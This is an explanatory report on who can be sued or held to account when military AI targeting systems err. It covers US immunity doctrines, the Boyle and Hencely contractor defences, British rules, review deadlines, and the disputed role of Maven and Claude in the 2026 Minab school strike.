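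Judges often dismiss cases because of immunity or preemption before discovery begins. If the defendant is immune, a court cannot hold it liable, whatever the facts. Preemption means that federal law displaces the state law that the injured person wants to sue under. Judges tend to decide both questions early, so a case about a strike may end before anyone outside the army has seen the AI system's log.

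Most claims for injury are tort claims, which allege a civil wrong such as carelessness. The injured person can try to sue the government, the official who made the decision or the company that supplied the system. Under US law, three typical claimants would generally fare as follows.

| Claimant | Against the government | Against the official | Against the contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier injured on duty | No, under the *Feres* doctrine | No | Possible, if the military did not order or authorise what went wrong |
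| Foreign civilian injured abroad | No, under the foreign country exception and usually the combatant activities exception | No, in almost every case | Possible on the same condition, though foreign law may apply |
| Citizen injured at home | Possible for carelessness, but not for policy choices | Rarely | Possible on the same condition |

### The injured soldier

Nobody can sue the United States without its consent, a rule called sovereign immunity. Until 1946, people injured by federal employees mostly had to ask Congress to pass a private bill to compensate them. That year, Congress consented to many suits over these injuries in the Federal Tort Claims Act, with a list of exceptions. The government paid about $525 million under the Act in fiscal year 2022, according to *The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA)* (Contino and Kuersten, 2023).

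Soldiers can recover little under the Act because of *Feres v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1950. One soldier had died in a barracks fire, another had died after surgery, and an Army surgeon had left a towel in the abdomen of a third. The court held that the government is not liable for injuries that arise from activity "incident to" military service, although the Act itself excludes only claims arising from combatant activities in wartime.

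Lower courts have applied *Feres* far from any battlefield. In 2021 Staff Sergeant Cameron Beck was riding his motorcycle home for lunch from an Air Force base in Missouri when a civilian federal employee, distracted by her phone, turned a government van in front of him. He died at the scene and the driver pleaded guilty, but the courts dismissed his widow's suit. The Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal, *Beck v. United States*, in November 2025. Justices Clarence Thomas and Sonia Sotomayor criticised *Feres* in separate opinions. Thomas would have heard the case, while Sotomayor thought Congress should fix the problem.

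If targeting software mistook a US patrol for an enemy column, the survivors could not sue the Army. They would receive disability benefits, but the benefits process does not require anyone to explain the mistake. They could not sue the officer who relied on the software either, because a 1988 law generally makes the United States the defendant when a federal employee causes harm on the job, and *Feres* then bars the suit.

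### The foreign civilian

The foreign country exception covers any injury suffered abroad, even if the mistake happened in the United States. Contino and Kuersten describe a case in which Air Force officials in California approved a family's move to a base in Spain with substandard medical facilities. A daughter was born there prematurely and was injured at birth. An appeals court held that the family could not sue because the injury happened in Spain. Similarly, if an engineer in Virginia chose the wrong threshold and an officer in Nevada approved the strike, a family in Yemen would have no claim under the Act.

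The official is protected too. In 1991 the Supreme Court held that the 1988 law shields federal employees even when an exception bars any claim against the government. That case concerned a military doctor in Italy, but the same reasoning applies to an officer who approves a strike.

Courts can still dismiss a case when the plaintiffs ask for a ruling instead of money. In 2012 a US drone strike in Yemen killed Salem bin Ali Jaber, an imam who preached against al-Qaeda, and a relative who was a policeman. Their family asked the court to declare the strike unlawful. The D.C. Circuit dismissed the case in 2017 under the political question doctrine, which bars courts from deciding matters that the Constitution leaves to Congress or the President. Judge Janice Rogers Brown agreed that precedent required dismissal, but she called congressional oversight "a joke" and asked who would provide a check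 on such strikes.

A foreign civilian has better prospects when suing a contractor. Three Iraqis who had been held at Abu Ghraib prison sued CACI, a company that supplied interrogators to the US Army. They used the Alien Tort Statute, which lets foreigners sue in US courts over certain violations of international law. A jury awarded them $42 million in 2024, 16 years after they sued, and a divided Fourth Circuit ruled for them in 2026.

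Koesters and Lemons's essay *The Dual-Use AI Boom* suggests that claimants could try the same conspiracy claim against companies that supply AI targeting systems. That would be difficult. The Iraqis had to connect CACI to soldiers' abuse of prisoners, and a supplier has not conspired with anyone if its software simply makes a mistake. The Supreme Court has also repeatedly narrowed the statute.

### The citizen at home

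Suppose an Army drone on a training flight in Arizona misidentifies its landing site and crashes into a house. The crash happened in the United States and did not involve combat, so the owner can sue the government unless the discretionary function exception applies.

To apply that exception, courts ask first whether the employee had a choice, and then whether it was the kind of choice that involves public policy. In a 1988 case, officials had licensed a polio vaccine without first receiving test data that the law required. They had no choice about that requirement, so the suit could continue. In another case, a prisoner stabbed by gang members claimed that officials should have separated him from them. An appeals court dismissed the claim because the rules let officials weigh several factors.

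The owner of the house would therefore want to find a specific order that the Army ignored, such as "test the landing software in high wind before each new release". A duty to use "appropriate levels of human judgment", the phrase in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, would probably leave the Army too much choice for the lawsuit to succeed. A vague internal rule is hard to audit and can also protect the government from a lawsuit.

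Constitutional claims face other obstacles. A citizen who suspects the military of using AI to search their data has to show that it probably did so, which can be difficult if the search is secret. The Supreme Court has also made damages claims against individual federal officials very hard to win. In 2014 a judge dismissed a suit against senior officials over drone strikes in Yemen that killed three Americans, including Anwar al-Awlaki, reasoning partly that courts should not create a damages remedy in that setting.

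### *Boyle* and the helicopter hatch

The contractor is often the only party that can be sued. David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, died in 1983 after his helicopter crashed into the sea. He survived the crash but could not get out because the escape hatch opened outwards and water pressure held it shut. *Boyle as Constitutional Preemption* (2025) explains that his estate could sue neither the United States nor the officials who had approved the helicopter's design. His father sued the manufacturer under Virginia law, and a jury awarded $725,000.

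The Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988) set out when federal law displaces such a claim. By five votes to four, the justices held that a supplier is not liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if three conditions hold:

- the United States approved reasonably precise specifications
- the equipment conformed to them
- the supplier warned the United States about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

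Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that designing military equipment involves trading off safety against combat effectiveness, and that Congress wrote the discretionary function exception to keep juries from second-guessing such choices. If people could sue manufacturers over the same choices, he argued, manufacturers would raise their prices and the government would end up paying. The warning condition removes a supplier's incentive to protect its contract by keeping quiet about a risk.

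Scalia gave two examples of claims that would normally survive. If the government orders a stock helicopter by its model number, it has no particular interest in which way the hatch opens. If it orders an air conditioner and specifies only the cooling capacity, the manufacturer can provide that capacity and also include a safety feature that state law requires.

Justice William Brennan objected in dissent that contractors had long asked Congress for this protection and Congress had refused. The Act does not apply to contractors, so the defence was the court's own creation.

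### *Hencely* and the Bagram bombing

Over the next two decades, some appeals courts extended *Boyle* to contractors' work in war zones. The Supreme Court ended the broadest version of that extension in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* on 22 April 2026.

On Veterans Day in 2016, Army Specialist Winston Hencely, who was 20, saw a man walking towards a 5K race at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan and tried to question him. The man, Ahmad Nayeb, detonated a suicide vest. The explosion killed five people and wounded 17, including Hencely, whose fractured skull and brain injuries left him permanently disabled.

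Nayeb was a Taliban operative who worked on the base for a subcontractor of Fluor, a logistics company. The Army had pushed its contractors to hire Afghans and had approved Nayeb despite knowing he had once been involved with the Taliban. But it required Fluor to escort workers like him outside their work sites and keep them in constant view.

Army investigators found that Fluor's supervisors did not properly understand who was responsible for watching Nayeb. He built the bomb with tools he had signed out but did not need for his job. Fluor relied on a sign-out system run by another Afghan employee instead of escorting him off the base after his shift, and on the day of the attack he was missing for nearly an hour before anyone noticed. The investigators called Fluor's complacency and poor supervision the primary contributing factor.

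Hencely sued Fluor for negligence under South Carolina law. The lower courts dismissed his case because Fluor was part of combatant activities under military command. The Fourth Circuit thought this barred the suit even if Fluor had disobeyed the Army.

The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. Thomas wrote that *Boyle* protects a contractor only when the government directed it to do what it is being sued for. Fluor's contract was like the one for the air conditioner, because the Army had told the company to hire Afghans but had not told it to leave Nayeb unsupervised. The government had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct Hencely complained of, so his claims could proceed.

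Thomas also rejected the argument that the Constitution's war powers rule out such suits. As early as 1804, the court had held a Navy captain liable for seizing a Danish ship on orders that went beyond the law.

Justice Samuel Alito dissented, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh. He argued that the Constitution leaves war entirely to the federal government, so state tort law should not apply on a base in an active war zone. The military had made a strategic decision to hire Afghans despite an obvious risk, and a jury might judge that decision because Fluor planned to blame the military. Alito also thought a court might have to apply Afghan law as it stood in 2016, because South Carolina generally uses the law of the place where the injury happened.

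The ruling sent the case back to the lower courts, where Hencely still has to prove his claims against Fluor. Lawyers for contractors disagree about how much has changed. In Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026), one says the decision "does not change anything" for a contractor that did what it was told, while another calls the new standard "unworkable" because the military often tells contractors what to support but not how. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) concludes that the ruling displaced similar tests in other appeals courts, including one that the D.C. Circuit used in 2009 to dismiss claims by Abu Ghraib detainees.

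A second ruling this year also makes discovery more likely. Contractors have a related defence, from the 1940 case *Yearsley*, for work that the government validly authorised and directed. According to the National Law Review's *Implications of Recent and Upcoming Supreme Court Decisions for Government Contractors* (2026), the Supreme Court unanimously limited contractors' ability to appeal immediately when a judge rejects this defence. They generally have to keep defending the case before appealing.

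### Is an AI model a stock product?

No court appears to have applied *Boyle* or *Hencely* to a military AI system, so any answer is a prediction based on the two opinions.

If the Army buys the same version of a language model that a bank could buy, the model resembles the stock helicopter discussed in *Boyle*. The Army chose the product but not how it behaves, so the supplier would probably have little protection under *Boyle*.

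The answer could differ for features that the military ordered. For example, the disputed Pentagon document about OpenAI's models included a request for "minimal refusal rates", a phrase OpenAI says it rejected. If a supplier agreed to such a term, warned of the danger and delivered what the Pentagon wanted, someone who sued over harm from a request the model did not refuse would in effect be challenging the Pentagon's choice. But if the same model also confused clinics with command posts, that error would not be something the Pentagon had ordered.

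Whether the company sells a product or a service also matters. *Boyle* concerned equipment, while *Hencely* concerned work a contractor performed. An AI company may sell both if it licenses a model and sends engineers to a military headquarters to adjust it. An engineer who ignores an instruction there is in much the same position as Fluor's supervisors.

### Can anyone approve learned behaviour?

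*Boyle* requires "reasonably precise specifications", which suits older military software better than AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) contrasts current models with the Aegis and Patriot air defence systems, which follow rules that engineers wrote and can trace. The Army could in principle read and approve such a rule. A trained model contains no written rule such as "a clinic with an antenna scores 74" for the Army to approve in advance.

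Koesters and Lemons think AI suppliers will find all three of *Boyle*'s conditions harder to meet. Specifications for AI tend to describe what the system should achieve, and a system can only probably conform to them. A contract for software that finds 95% of missile launchers is close to Scalia's example of a contract for an air conditioner with a certain cooling capacity.

Suppliers have a good counterargument that the military can approve behaviour by testing it. In *Lewis v. Babcock Industries* (1993), an appeals court held that the government approves a design if it reorders a product knowing about its defect. Suppose the Army learns from a test report that antennas raise clinics' scores, and renews the contract without asking for a change. The supplier could say that the Army had accepted this flaw. The argument is much weaker for a mistake nobody had seen, or a flaw that appeared when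 the supplier retrained the model after the test.

The warning condition covers only dangers the supplier knows about. A company that has never tested its software on clinics has nothing to report, so the condition does little to encourage testing, though it does discourage concealment. If the other two conditions are not met, the company can still be sued for carelessness, and not testing may be careless.

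Suppliers may answer that they could not have foreseen the error. The Future of Life Institute's *Who's to Blame (Part 5)* points out that designers cannot control or predict everything a system will learn after it leaves them. Whether an error was foreseeable depends largely on how specifically a court frames the question. Nobody could have predicted a score of 74 for one building, but any company that sells targeting software should expect it to flag some medical sites.

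### Who authorised the mistake?

An "any lawful use" clause lets the military use a model for targeting, but it does not require the supplier to build a model that gives wrong results. The clause would therefore be a weak defence against a claim that the supplier built the software carelessly.

The supplier would have a stronger defense if it pointed to decisions the military may have made itself, such as setting the threshold, supplying the map data or giving an officer 20 seconds to check each target. According to Lawfare, the Pentagon's process for choosing targets, not the use of AI, was to blame for one mistaken strike that killed children. If the same is true of another strike, the right defendant is the military, which is immune from suit, and not the software company.

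### One strike under two contracts

Suppose an American soldier is delivering medicine to the clinic in the earlier hypothetical when the missile hits. The clinic had scored 74, above the threshold of 70. *Feres* bars the soldier from suing the Army, so the soldier sues the software company.

| | Contract A | Contract B |
|---|---|---|
| What the Army ordered | Add 20 points for any rooftop antenna | Load the Army's list of protected medical sites every week and exclude them |
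| What the company did | Added the 20 points | Did not load the list for two months |
| What it told the Army | That clinics with antennas would score too high | Nothing |
| Likely result | Preempted | Not preempted |

Under contract A, the clinic would have scored 54 without the antenna rule. The Army approved a precise specification, the software followed it and the company gave a warning, so the soldier's complaint is about the Army's own choice. Under contract B, the clinic was on the latest list. The company did not follow an express instruction, which puts it in Fluor's position.

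Even under contract B the soldier might not win. The company would argue that the major caused the strike by lowering the threshold from 90 to 70, though the state secrets privilege could keep the evidence for that out of court. But if a court found the company partly at fault, the company might have to pay all of the soldier's compensatory damages. Alito noted that under South Carolina law Fluor could owe all of Hencely's even if the military shared the blame, because nobody can sue the military.

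A supplier is more exposed to lawsuits when its contract describes only the desired result than when the contract specifies each feature. Suppliers therefore have a reason to ask for detailed specifications and to put their warnings in writing. A supplier may be able to defeat a lawsuit with these documents, but they would also give a congressional committee a clear record of what the Army ordered and what it knew.

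Under the False Claims Act, whistleblowers can sue a contractor on the government's behalf for lying to get paid, even if they were not harmed themselves, and keep a share of any money recovered. Koesters and Lemons list statements about accuracy, hallucination rates and human controls among the possible grounds. Such a case could reveal a company's internal error rates, but it would address whether the company cheated the government, not whether a strike was justified.

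### Indemnities

One of the lawyers who spoke to Bloomberg Law expects contractors to respond to *Hencely* by asking the government for indemnities, which are promises to cover their losses, or else by raising their prices.

Agencies generally need authority from Congress before they can promise to pay an unlimited sum. A 1958 law, Public Law 85-804, lets the Pentagon indemnify contractors against "unusually hazardous" risks. The standard indemnity clause excludes wilful misconduct by the company's senior managers. It also requires the company to tell the government about any claim and lets the government direct the legal defence.

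An indemnity, unlike an immunity, does not stop a lawsuit, but it can put the Pentagon in charge of defending a case about its own strike. A settlement would end the case without a public finding. Contracting officers must define the risk that the indemnity covers. A reviewer should ask for that definition, because it may show which AI failures the Pentagon considered dangerous when it signed the contract.

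### Payments to victims

Armed forces sometimes pay harmed civilians without admitting liability. The US Foreign Claims Act covers accidents such as a crash with an Army truck, but not harm from combat. For combat harm, commanders can offer condolence payments, which no court can order. A 2019 law authorised up to $3 million a year for these payments, but the Pentagon reported making none in 2020.

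In October 2015 a US gunship destroyed a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The crew had mistaken it for a Taliban-held building. The military offered $6,000 for each person killed and $3,000 for each injured. It also published a heavily redacted investigation of thousands of pages, which is probably more than the victims would have obtained by suing.

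Military payments can reach people much faster than compensation from a lawsuit. But the military decides whether to pay, how much, and whether to explain what happened, so a family that accepts $6,000 may never find out whether software put the building on a target list.

### Command responsibility

Criminal law is another way to hold an individual responsible. Under command responsibility, a commander can be guilty of crimes by subordinates if the commander knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them.

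Command responsibility fits AI errors poorly because it requires that someone else committed a crime. Software cannot commit one, and an officer who honestly relied on it probably has not either. The University of Miami International and Comparative Law Review's *AI Defense Contracts and the Legal Limits of Autonomous Weapons* calls this kind of problem an "accountability gap". The gap is narrower if a commander keeps using a system after learning that it regularly flags clinics as targets, since that may amount to recklessness, which some courts treat as enough for a war crime.

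The military can discipline an officer for neglecting a duty even if the officer committed no war crime. After the Kunduz hospital strike, the US military disciplined 16 people but charged nobody with a crime. It decided all of those cases itself, so the process was not external review.

### The British rules

British soldiers have been able to sue the Ministry of Defence since 1987, when Parliament repealed a bar similar to *Feres*. Their main obstacle is combat immunity, a judge-made rule that soldiers and the ministry owe no duty of care during active operations. In 1996 the Court of Appeal used it to reject a claim by a soldier whose hearing was damaged when his sergeant fired a howitzer during the 1991 Gulf War.

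A case from the Iraq war shows the limits of combat immunity. In 2003, one British Challenger tank fired on another by mistake and killed two of its crew. Claimants argued that the Ministry of Defence should have provided equipment to identify friendly vehicles and better training in recognising them. In *Smith v Ministry of Defence*, the UK Supreme Court ruled in 2013 by four votes to three that these claims could go to trial. It held that combat immunity should be interpreted narrowly and does not automatically cover decisions about equipment and training made far from the fighting.

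If targeting software mistook friendly troops for enemies and a British soldier was injured as a result, the soldier might be able to sue over the decision to buy the software or the failure to test it, but not over an officer's decision to fire during a battle. If the soldier were American, the US government would be immune from both claims.

Foreign civilians have also won cases in Britain, where the High Court awarded damages in 2017 to four Iraqi men over their detention or mistreatment by British forces. But the Supreme Court confirmed the same year that foreigners cannot sue in tort over some inherently governmental acts that the government authorised as part of a military operation abroad.

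The Overseas Operations Act 2021 narrowed these routes. Courts can no longer give people more than roughly six years to bring injury and human rights claims against the government over operations abroad. After five years, prosecutors may charge service personnel over such operations only in exceptional cases, although this limit does not apply to torture, war crimes or sexual offences.

### Whether lawsuits would distort battlefield judgment

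The main argument against liability is that it would make people fight badly. A commander who expects to be cross-examined may hold fire even when waiting is more dangerous. In *Hencely*, Alito quoted retired officers who warned that contractors would have to weigh military needs against "what a judge or jury might say years after the fact". He also feared that soldiers would question their own commanders under oath, which could damage discipline.

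Liability could also lead AI suppliers to make their software too cautious. A company that might pay millions if its software flags a clinic as a target, but nothing if it misses a missile launcher, has a reason to make the software flag fewer targets, even if it then misses more launchers. Soldiers could die as a result, and their families would struggle to prove why.

This is a strong argument for protecting decisions made under fire, and for letting the military choose how much risk to accept. *Boyle* already protects suppliers that build what the military precisely specified, and *Hencely* leaves that protection in place. If the Army decides that failing to detect launchers is worse than flagging too many buildings, it can write that preference into the specification.

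The argument is much weaker for a company that ignores its instructions. The Army wanted Nayeb escorted, and under contract B it wanted the list of medical sites loaded every week. A supplier that has to pay for skipping the update has more reason to do what the commander asked. In 2008 the Pentagon told contractors not to expect the government's immunity to protect them from liability for their own actions.

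## When each mechanism takes effect and how long it lasts

A judge applies liability rules only after someone has suffered harm and sued. By then, years may have passed since an official wrote the description that kept the software out of a weapons review. A reviewer needs to know when each mechanism acted, because early ones usually leave different gaps from late ones.

| Mechanism | What triggers it | When it acts | How long it lasts | Who can reverse it | What the reviewer loses |
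|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | An office describes what the system is for | Before purchase or use | Until officials move the system to another category | The office, its superiors, or Congress by changing the rule | Authority, and often notice |
| Statutory exemption | A use falls within the law's exclusion, or an official finds that it does | Before use | As long as the use and the law stay the same | The legislature, or a court that reads the exclusion narrowly | Authority, and any records the law would have required |
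| Procurement route | A buying office chooses the type of agreement | At purchase | For the agreement and often its follow-on production | The buying office at renewal, or Congress | Notice, and evidence that the supplier holds |
| Classification | An official marks information, or someone copies an earlier marking | Usually during the decision, as people create records | Normally 10 years or up to 25, sometimes longer | The agency, the appeals panel or the President, and occasionally a judge | Evidence, and sometimes notice |
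| Justification | An official gives a reason that no available record could contradict | During the decision, or when someone asks about it | Until a dated record or a witness turns up | The official, or a reviewer who can compel evidence | Reasons |
| Liability rules | Someone sues | After the harm | Permanently for that claim, once appeals end | A higher court, or Congress for later claims | A court's authority, and its power to compel evidence |

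The last column omits time to act because all six mechanisms can use it up. A reporter who sues for a copy of a two-year contract and wins after two years has the evidence but can no longer influence the contract.

The table lists the mechanisms in their usual order, which can vary. The Pentagon can place a programme under special access before it buys anything, and the government can claim the state secrets privilege only once there is a lawsuit.

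### Missing records and blocked records

Many of the records a reviewer wants exist only because a rule required someone to write them. If an office describes a targeting program as decision support, nobody has to prepare the test results, legal opinion and signed approvals that an autonomous weapon would need. A committee that later wins a subpoena dispute may find that these records were never written, in which case declassification can't help either.

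The later mechanisms mostly block the use of existing records. The accident report in *Reynolds* existed throughout the lawsuit, and a victim's daughter could still read it 52 years after the crash.

A reviewer who is refused a record should therefore ask whether it exists before arguing about access. If a risk assessment exists but is classified Secret, a cleared auditor may still be able to read it, or the reviewer may be able to appeal or get a redacted copy. If none was written because no rule required it, the reviewer has to reconstruct what happened by interviewing staff or running the old model again, if anyone kept it.

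The distinction has exceptions. Careful engineers test software even when no rule requires it, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires a written record when a weapon falls into an exempt category. A secret record can also be lost if the unit deletes its logs before the secrecy ends.

### How liability rules affect earlier decisions

Lawyers and insurers anticipate lawsuits long before any reach a judge. Because of *Boyle*, a supplier's lawyers may shape its specifications and warnings before it delivers anything.

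Insurers can have a similar effect. Standard commercial liability policies in the United States exclude injuries caused by war, so a company selling targeting software needs special cover, a government indemnity or enough money to bear the risk itself. An underwriter pricing special cover would want to know how often the software mistakes civilian sites for military ones and who can change its threshold. The company might have to run tests that no military rule required to answer these questions, and a later reviewer could ask for the results.

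Fear of a lawsuit can also lead people to write less down. A lawyer who expects the other side to demand internal emails may tell engineers to report worrying results only to the legal department, where legal privilege may protect those reports.

Immunity can affect which records the government keeps. A party to a US civil case must preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. If Army lawyers are confident that the *Feres* doctrine or the foreign country exception would end any case over a strike, they have less reason to stop routine deletion. Federal records law still requires agencies to keep many documents, but it may not cover every old software setting. Routine deletion could therefore erase a log in 2026 because lawyers expected a judge to dismiss any case in 2029. These effects follow from the incentives, but nobody appears to have measured their size for military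 AI.

### Working the deadlines

In the invented example, an Army drone misidentifies its landing site and crashes into a house in Arizona on 1 March 2026, and an official classifies the drone's log the same day. Under the Federal Tort Claims Act, the house's owner must file a written claim with the Army within two years. If the Army refuses the claim in writing, the owner has six months to sue. If the Army has not answered within six months, the owner can treat that as a refusal.

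| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| Deadline for the owner's claim | 1 March 2028 |
| End of secrecy, if the official chose 10 years | 1 March 2036 |
| End of secrecy, if the official chose 25 years | 1 March 2051 |

The claim deadline passes eight years before the shorter secrecy period ends and 23 years before the longer one does, so a claimant who waits for the log will file too late.

The owner can file without the log, because the claim only has to describe what happened and state a sum of money. The log's marking would not necessarily end the case later, but the state secrets privilege might. The two-year deadline generally starts when people know of their injury and its cause, even if they don't yet know that anyone was careless. Judges can extend it in unusual circumstances, but an owner who saw the drone hit the house would have trouble getting more time. Someone harmed by secret surveillance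 would have a better argument.

The contract deadlines are shorter. The Pentagon's two-year prototype agreement with OpenAI began in July 2025, so it should end in July 2027. Under the Freedom of Information Act, a reporter could sue for the text about eight weeks after the agreement began, with 22 months left, if they requested it on the first day, were refused after 20 working days, appealed at once and were refused again after another 20. The Intercept published the documents much later, when only ten months remained. The amendment that put OpenAI's models on classified networks left less time for a request, because it had only 16 or 17 months to run when the parties signed it.

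A supplier that objects to how the military uses its model may get no faster result, since an 18-month dispute that began in January 2026 would end at about the same time as the agreement. The supplier may also be unable to withdraw its model. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that commanders depended so heavily on Claude that, if Anthropic told the military to stop using it, the administration would use government powers to keep the model until a replacement was available.

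Congress's auditor has the longest period for review. If the agreement includes the standard audit clause, the auditor has access for three years after the final payment, which would last until July 2030 if the Pentagon makes that payment in July 2027. The auditor could still influence a production agreement that followed the prototype. If the prototype ended without one, the auditor could only draw lessons for the next purchase.

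### Two combinations

Mechanisms can be harder to overcome together than separately. Suppose a soldier injured in the clinic strike sues the software company. After *Hencely*, the case depends on whether the Army ordered what went wrong. The soldier says the Army told the company to exclude protected medical sites, while the company says the Army told it to add 20 points for every antenna. The specification that contains the answer is marked Secret.

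If the Defense Secretary claims the state secrets privilege and the judge upholds it, neither side can use the specification. The soldier might still find an engineer who can describe the missed updates without revealing a secret. But the company could reply that it cannot defend itself without the specification, and courts sometimes dismiss cases for that reason. In 2007 the D.C. Circuit limited this argument by requiring the judge to find that the defence would succeed, not just that it was plausible. In a court with a lower standard, a company that ignored its orders could escape liability because nobody is allowed to prove what the orders were.

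Only the government can claim the privilege, so the company does not control the outcome. Army officials who think the supplier let them down may prefer to release the specification, and then the lawsuit can continue.

The other combination starts with an exemption. Suppose nobody had to test how often officers accept the software's mistakes, because the software is part of a national security system. After the strike, the defence ministry says that a trained officer approved every target. A committee with security clearance and a subpoena asks for evidence that officers catch errors, and learns that none exists.

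Declassifying every document would not help this committee. The committee could ask the army to test its officers with planted mistakes, but those officers would have heard about the clinic and would know that someone was checking, so the test would not show how officers worked on the day of the strike.

### The strike on the school in Minab

Missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between Iran and the US-Israeli alliance. Iranian officials put the death toll above 175, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). A United Nations fact-finding mission later counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). The UN figure may not be final,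 since a separate UN communication in July mentioned at least 168.

The evidence that the United States carried out the strike is strong, but the government has not formally accepted responsibility. On 5 March, Reuters reported that an initial military investigation had found US forces likely responsible. A *Washington Post* article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) on 11 March cited a US official and a person familiar with the targeting, who also said the investigation pointed to US forces. Yet on 24 June President Trump said, "I don't think it was us."

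In September the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had struck the school and that the strike was a war crime, according to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and the mission cannot bring criminal cases, according to CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026).

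News reports largely agree on how the mistake behind the Minab school strike began. The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards compound. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), which draws on a Bloomberg investigation, reports that satellite images taken years before the strike showed walls, separate entrances and a playground. Some US analysts had noticed the changes, but the main targeting database still listed the site as a Guards facility. The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, similarly describes a missed note from an analyst and computer systems that did not exchange information.

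Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command and is running the war, told senators in May that the investigation was complex because the school was on an active cruise missile base. But the walls and separate entrances suggest that the school was beside the base, and archived copies of the school's website also place it next to the Guards' compound.

### What is known about AI's part

Senior US officials said the Pentagon used an AI system, the Maven Smart System, to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons in the campaign as a whole (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). The attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*), or at least one every 86 seconds on average. We can infer little from that rate about how long anyone spent on the school, because planners can prepare fixed targets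 well in advance.

Accounts differ on whether AI contributed to this strike. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people. It explained that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, whereas the Guards' complex in Minab was a fixed site that the military already knew about. Ihor Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer with no inside knowledge of the strike, agreed. He told Military Times that the main problem was how close the military site was to the school.

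In September, people involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that AI had played a larger role. According to EconoTimes, they said the school was among the sites Maven recommended attacking on the first day. They also said some Central Command staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that work on target lists, which once took hours, had taken minutes. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

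In both accounts, the error started in an old record that people had failed to correct. Semafor's sources may be right that the site would have been on a target list without AI, and Bloomberg's may also be right that Maven's speed left people less opportunity to notice the error. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often come from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI can speed up this type of error if it simply copies what the military already does.

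Claude's role is even less certain. Investigators examined whether any AI model was to blame, according to a *New York Times* article (2026) reproduced by the monitoring group Airwars. The newspaper said Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. The Decoder writes that Claude, inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Neither report establishes that Claude processed any information about the school.

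David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a person made the final decision. He is probably right, since Bloomberg also describes a human decision process. But the Pentagon has not published what that person saw, how long they had or whether they knew of the analyst's warning. A person's approval would not settle whether the strike was lawful. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of the intent, knowledge or recklessness needed for a war crime.

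### What lawmakers asked and what they received

According to Jason Crow's office, the House Democrats asked in their letter of 12 March what part AI had played and what the military had done to limit and respond to civilian harm. They also called for the investigation's findings to be made public. By 7 April they had received a reply, which they called "completely unacceptable" in the office's release, *Crow, Jacobs, Ansari Blast Unacceptable Response from DoD on Civilian Harm* (2026).

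On 19 May, Cooper said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In June, senators from both parties tried a stronger method than a letter. Their version of the annual defence bill would limit Hegseth's office to 25% of its travel money until he gave the armed services committees several unredacted investigations, including the one on Minab. Newsday's *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026), an Associated Press story, said the Pentagon was believed to have completed that investigation in May. Congress had not finished the defence bill by early December, so the limit was not yet law.

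On 13 July, more than two dozen Democratic senators asked for an unclassified account within a week and a plan to prevent a repeat. A Pentagon official replied that the investigation was "ongoing". Crow wrote again on 13 October and asked Hegseth to give a release date by 26 October. On 15 October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until at least after the midterm elections on 3 November, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). On 26 November, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon still had not released its findings.

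Investigators have therefore published nothing, and almost everything known about their work comes from unnamed officials. The Democratic members who wrote the letters could not compel an answer. In any chamber where the elections gave Democrats a majority, they will choose the committee chairs in January and could then subpoena the report.

### Ordinary delay and deliberate delay

A serious investigation of a strike takes months, especially during a war. After the US attack on the hospital in Kunduz in October 2015, the military published its redacted investigation 209 days later. The Minab investigation had lasted that long by 25 September 2026, and 271 days by 26 November. In Kunduz, though, the US commander publicly called the strike a mistake within a week.

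Accounts differ on when investigators finished. *Gallego, Colleagues Demand Pentagon Release Long-Awaited Report on U.S. Bombing*, from Ruben Gallego's office, says they reportedly submitted their work in April, the Associated Press said they likely finished in May, and the Pentagon called the investigation ongoing in July. All three could be true, because lawyers and senior commanders normally review an investigation after it is submitted. CNN reported that the Pentagon had delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. That review might explain why the database was wrong, so a final report may have had to wait for it.

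Bloomberg's October report is the best evidence that officials later delayed publication on purpose. If it is accurate, the investigation had been nearly finished for months and the election was a reason for the delay. The Pentagon has not released any document confirming this.

The delay probably has little to do with AI. The senators who wanted to limit Hegseth's travel money also asked for three investigations into US strikes in Yemen that had taken place 14 months earlier, in April 2025.

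### Which gaps have a known cause

Only some of the gaps in the public account of Minab have a cause that any source supports.

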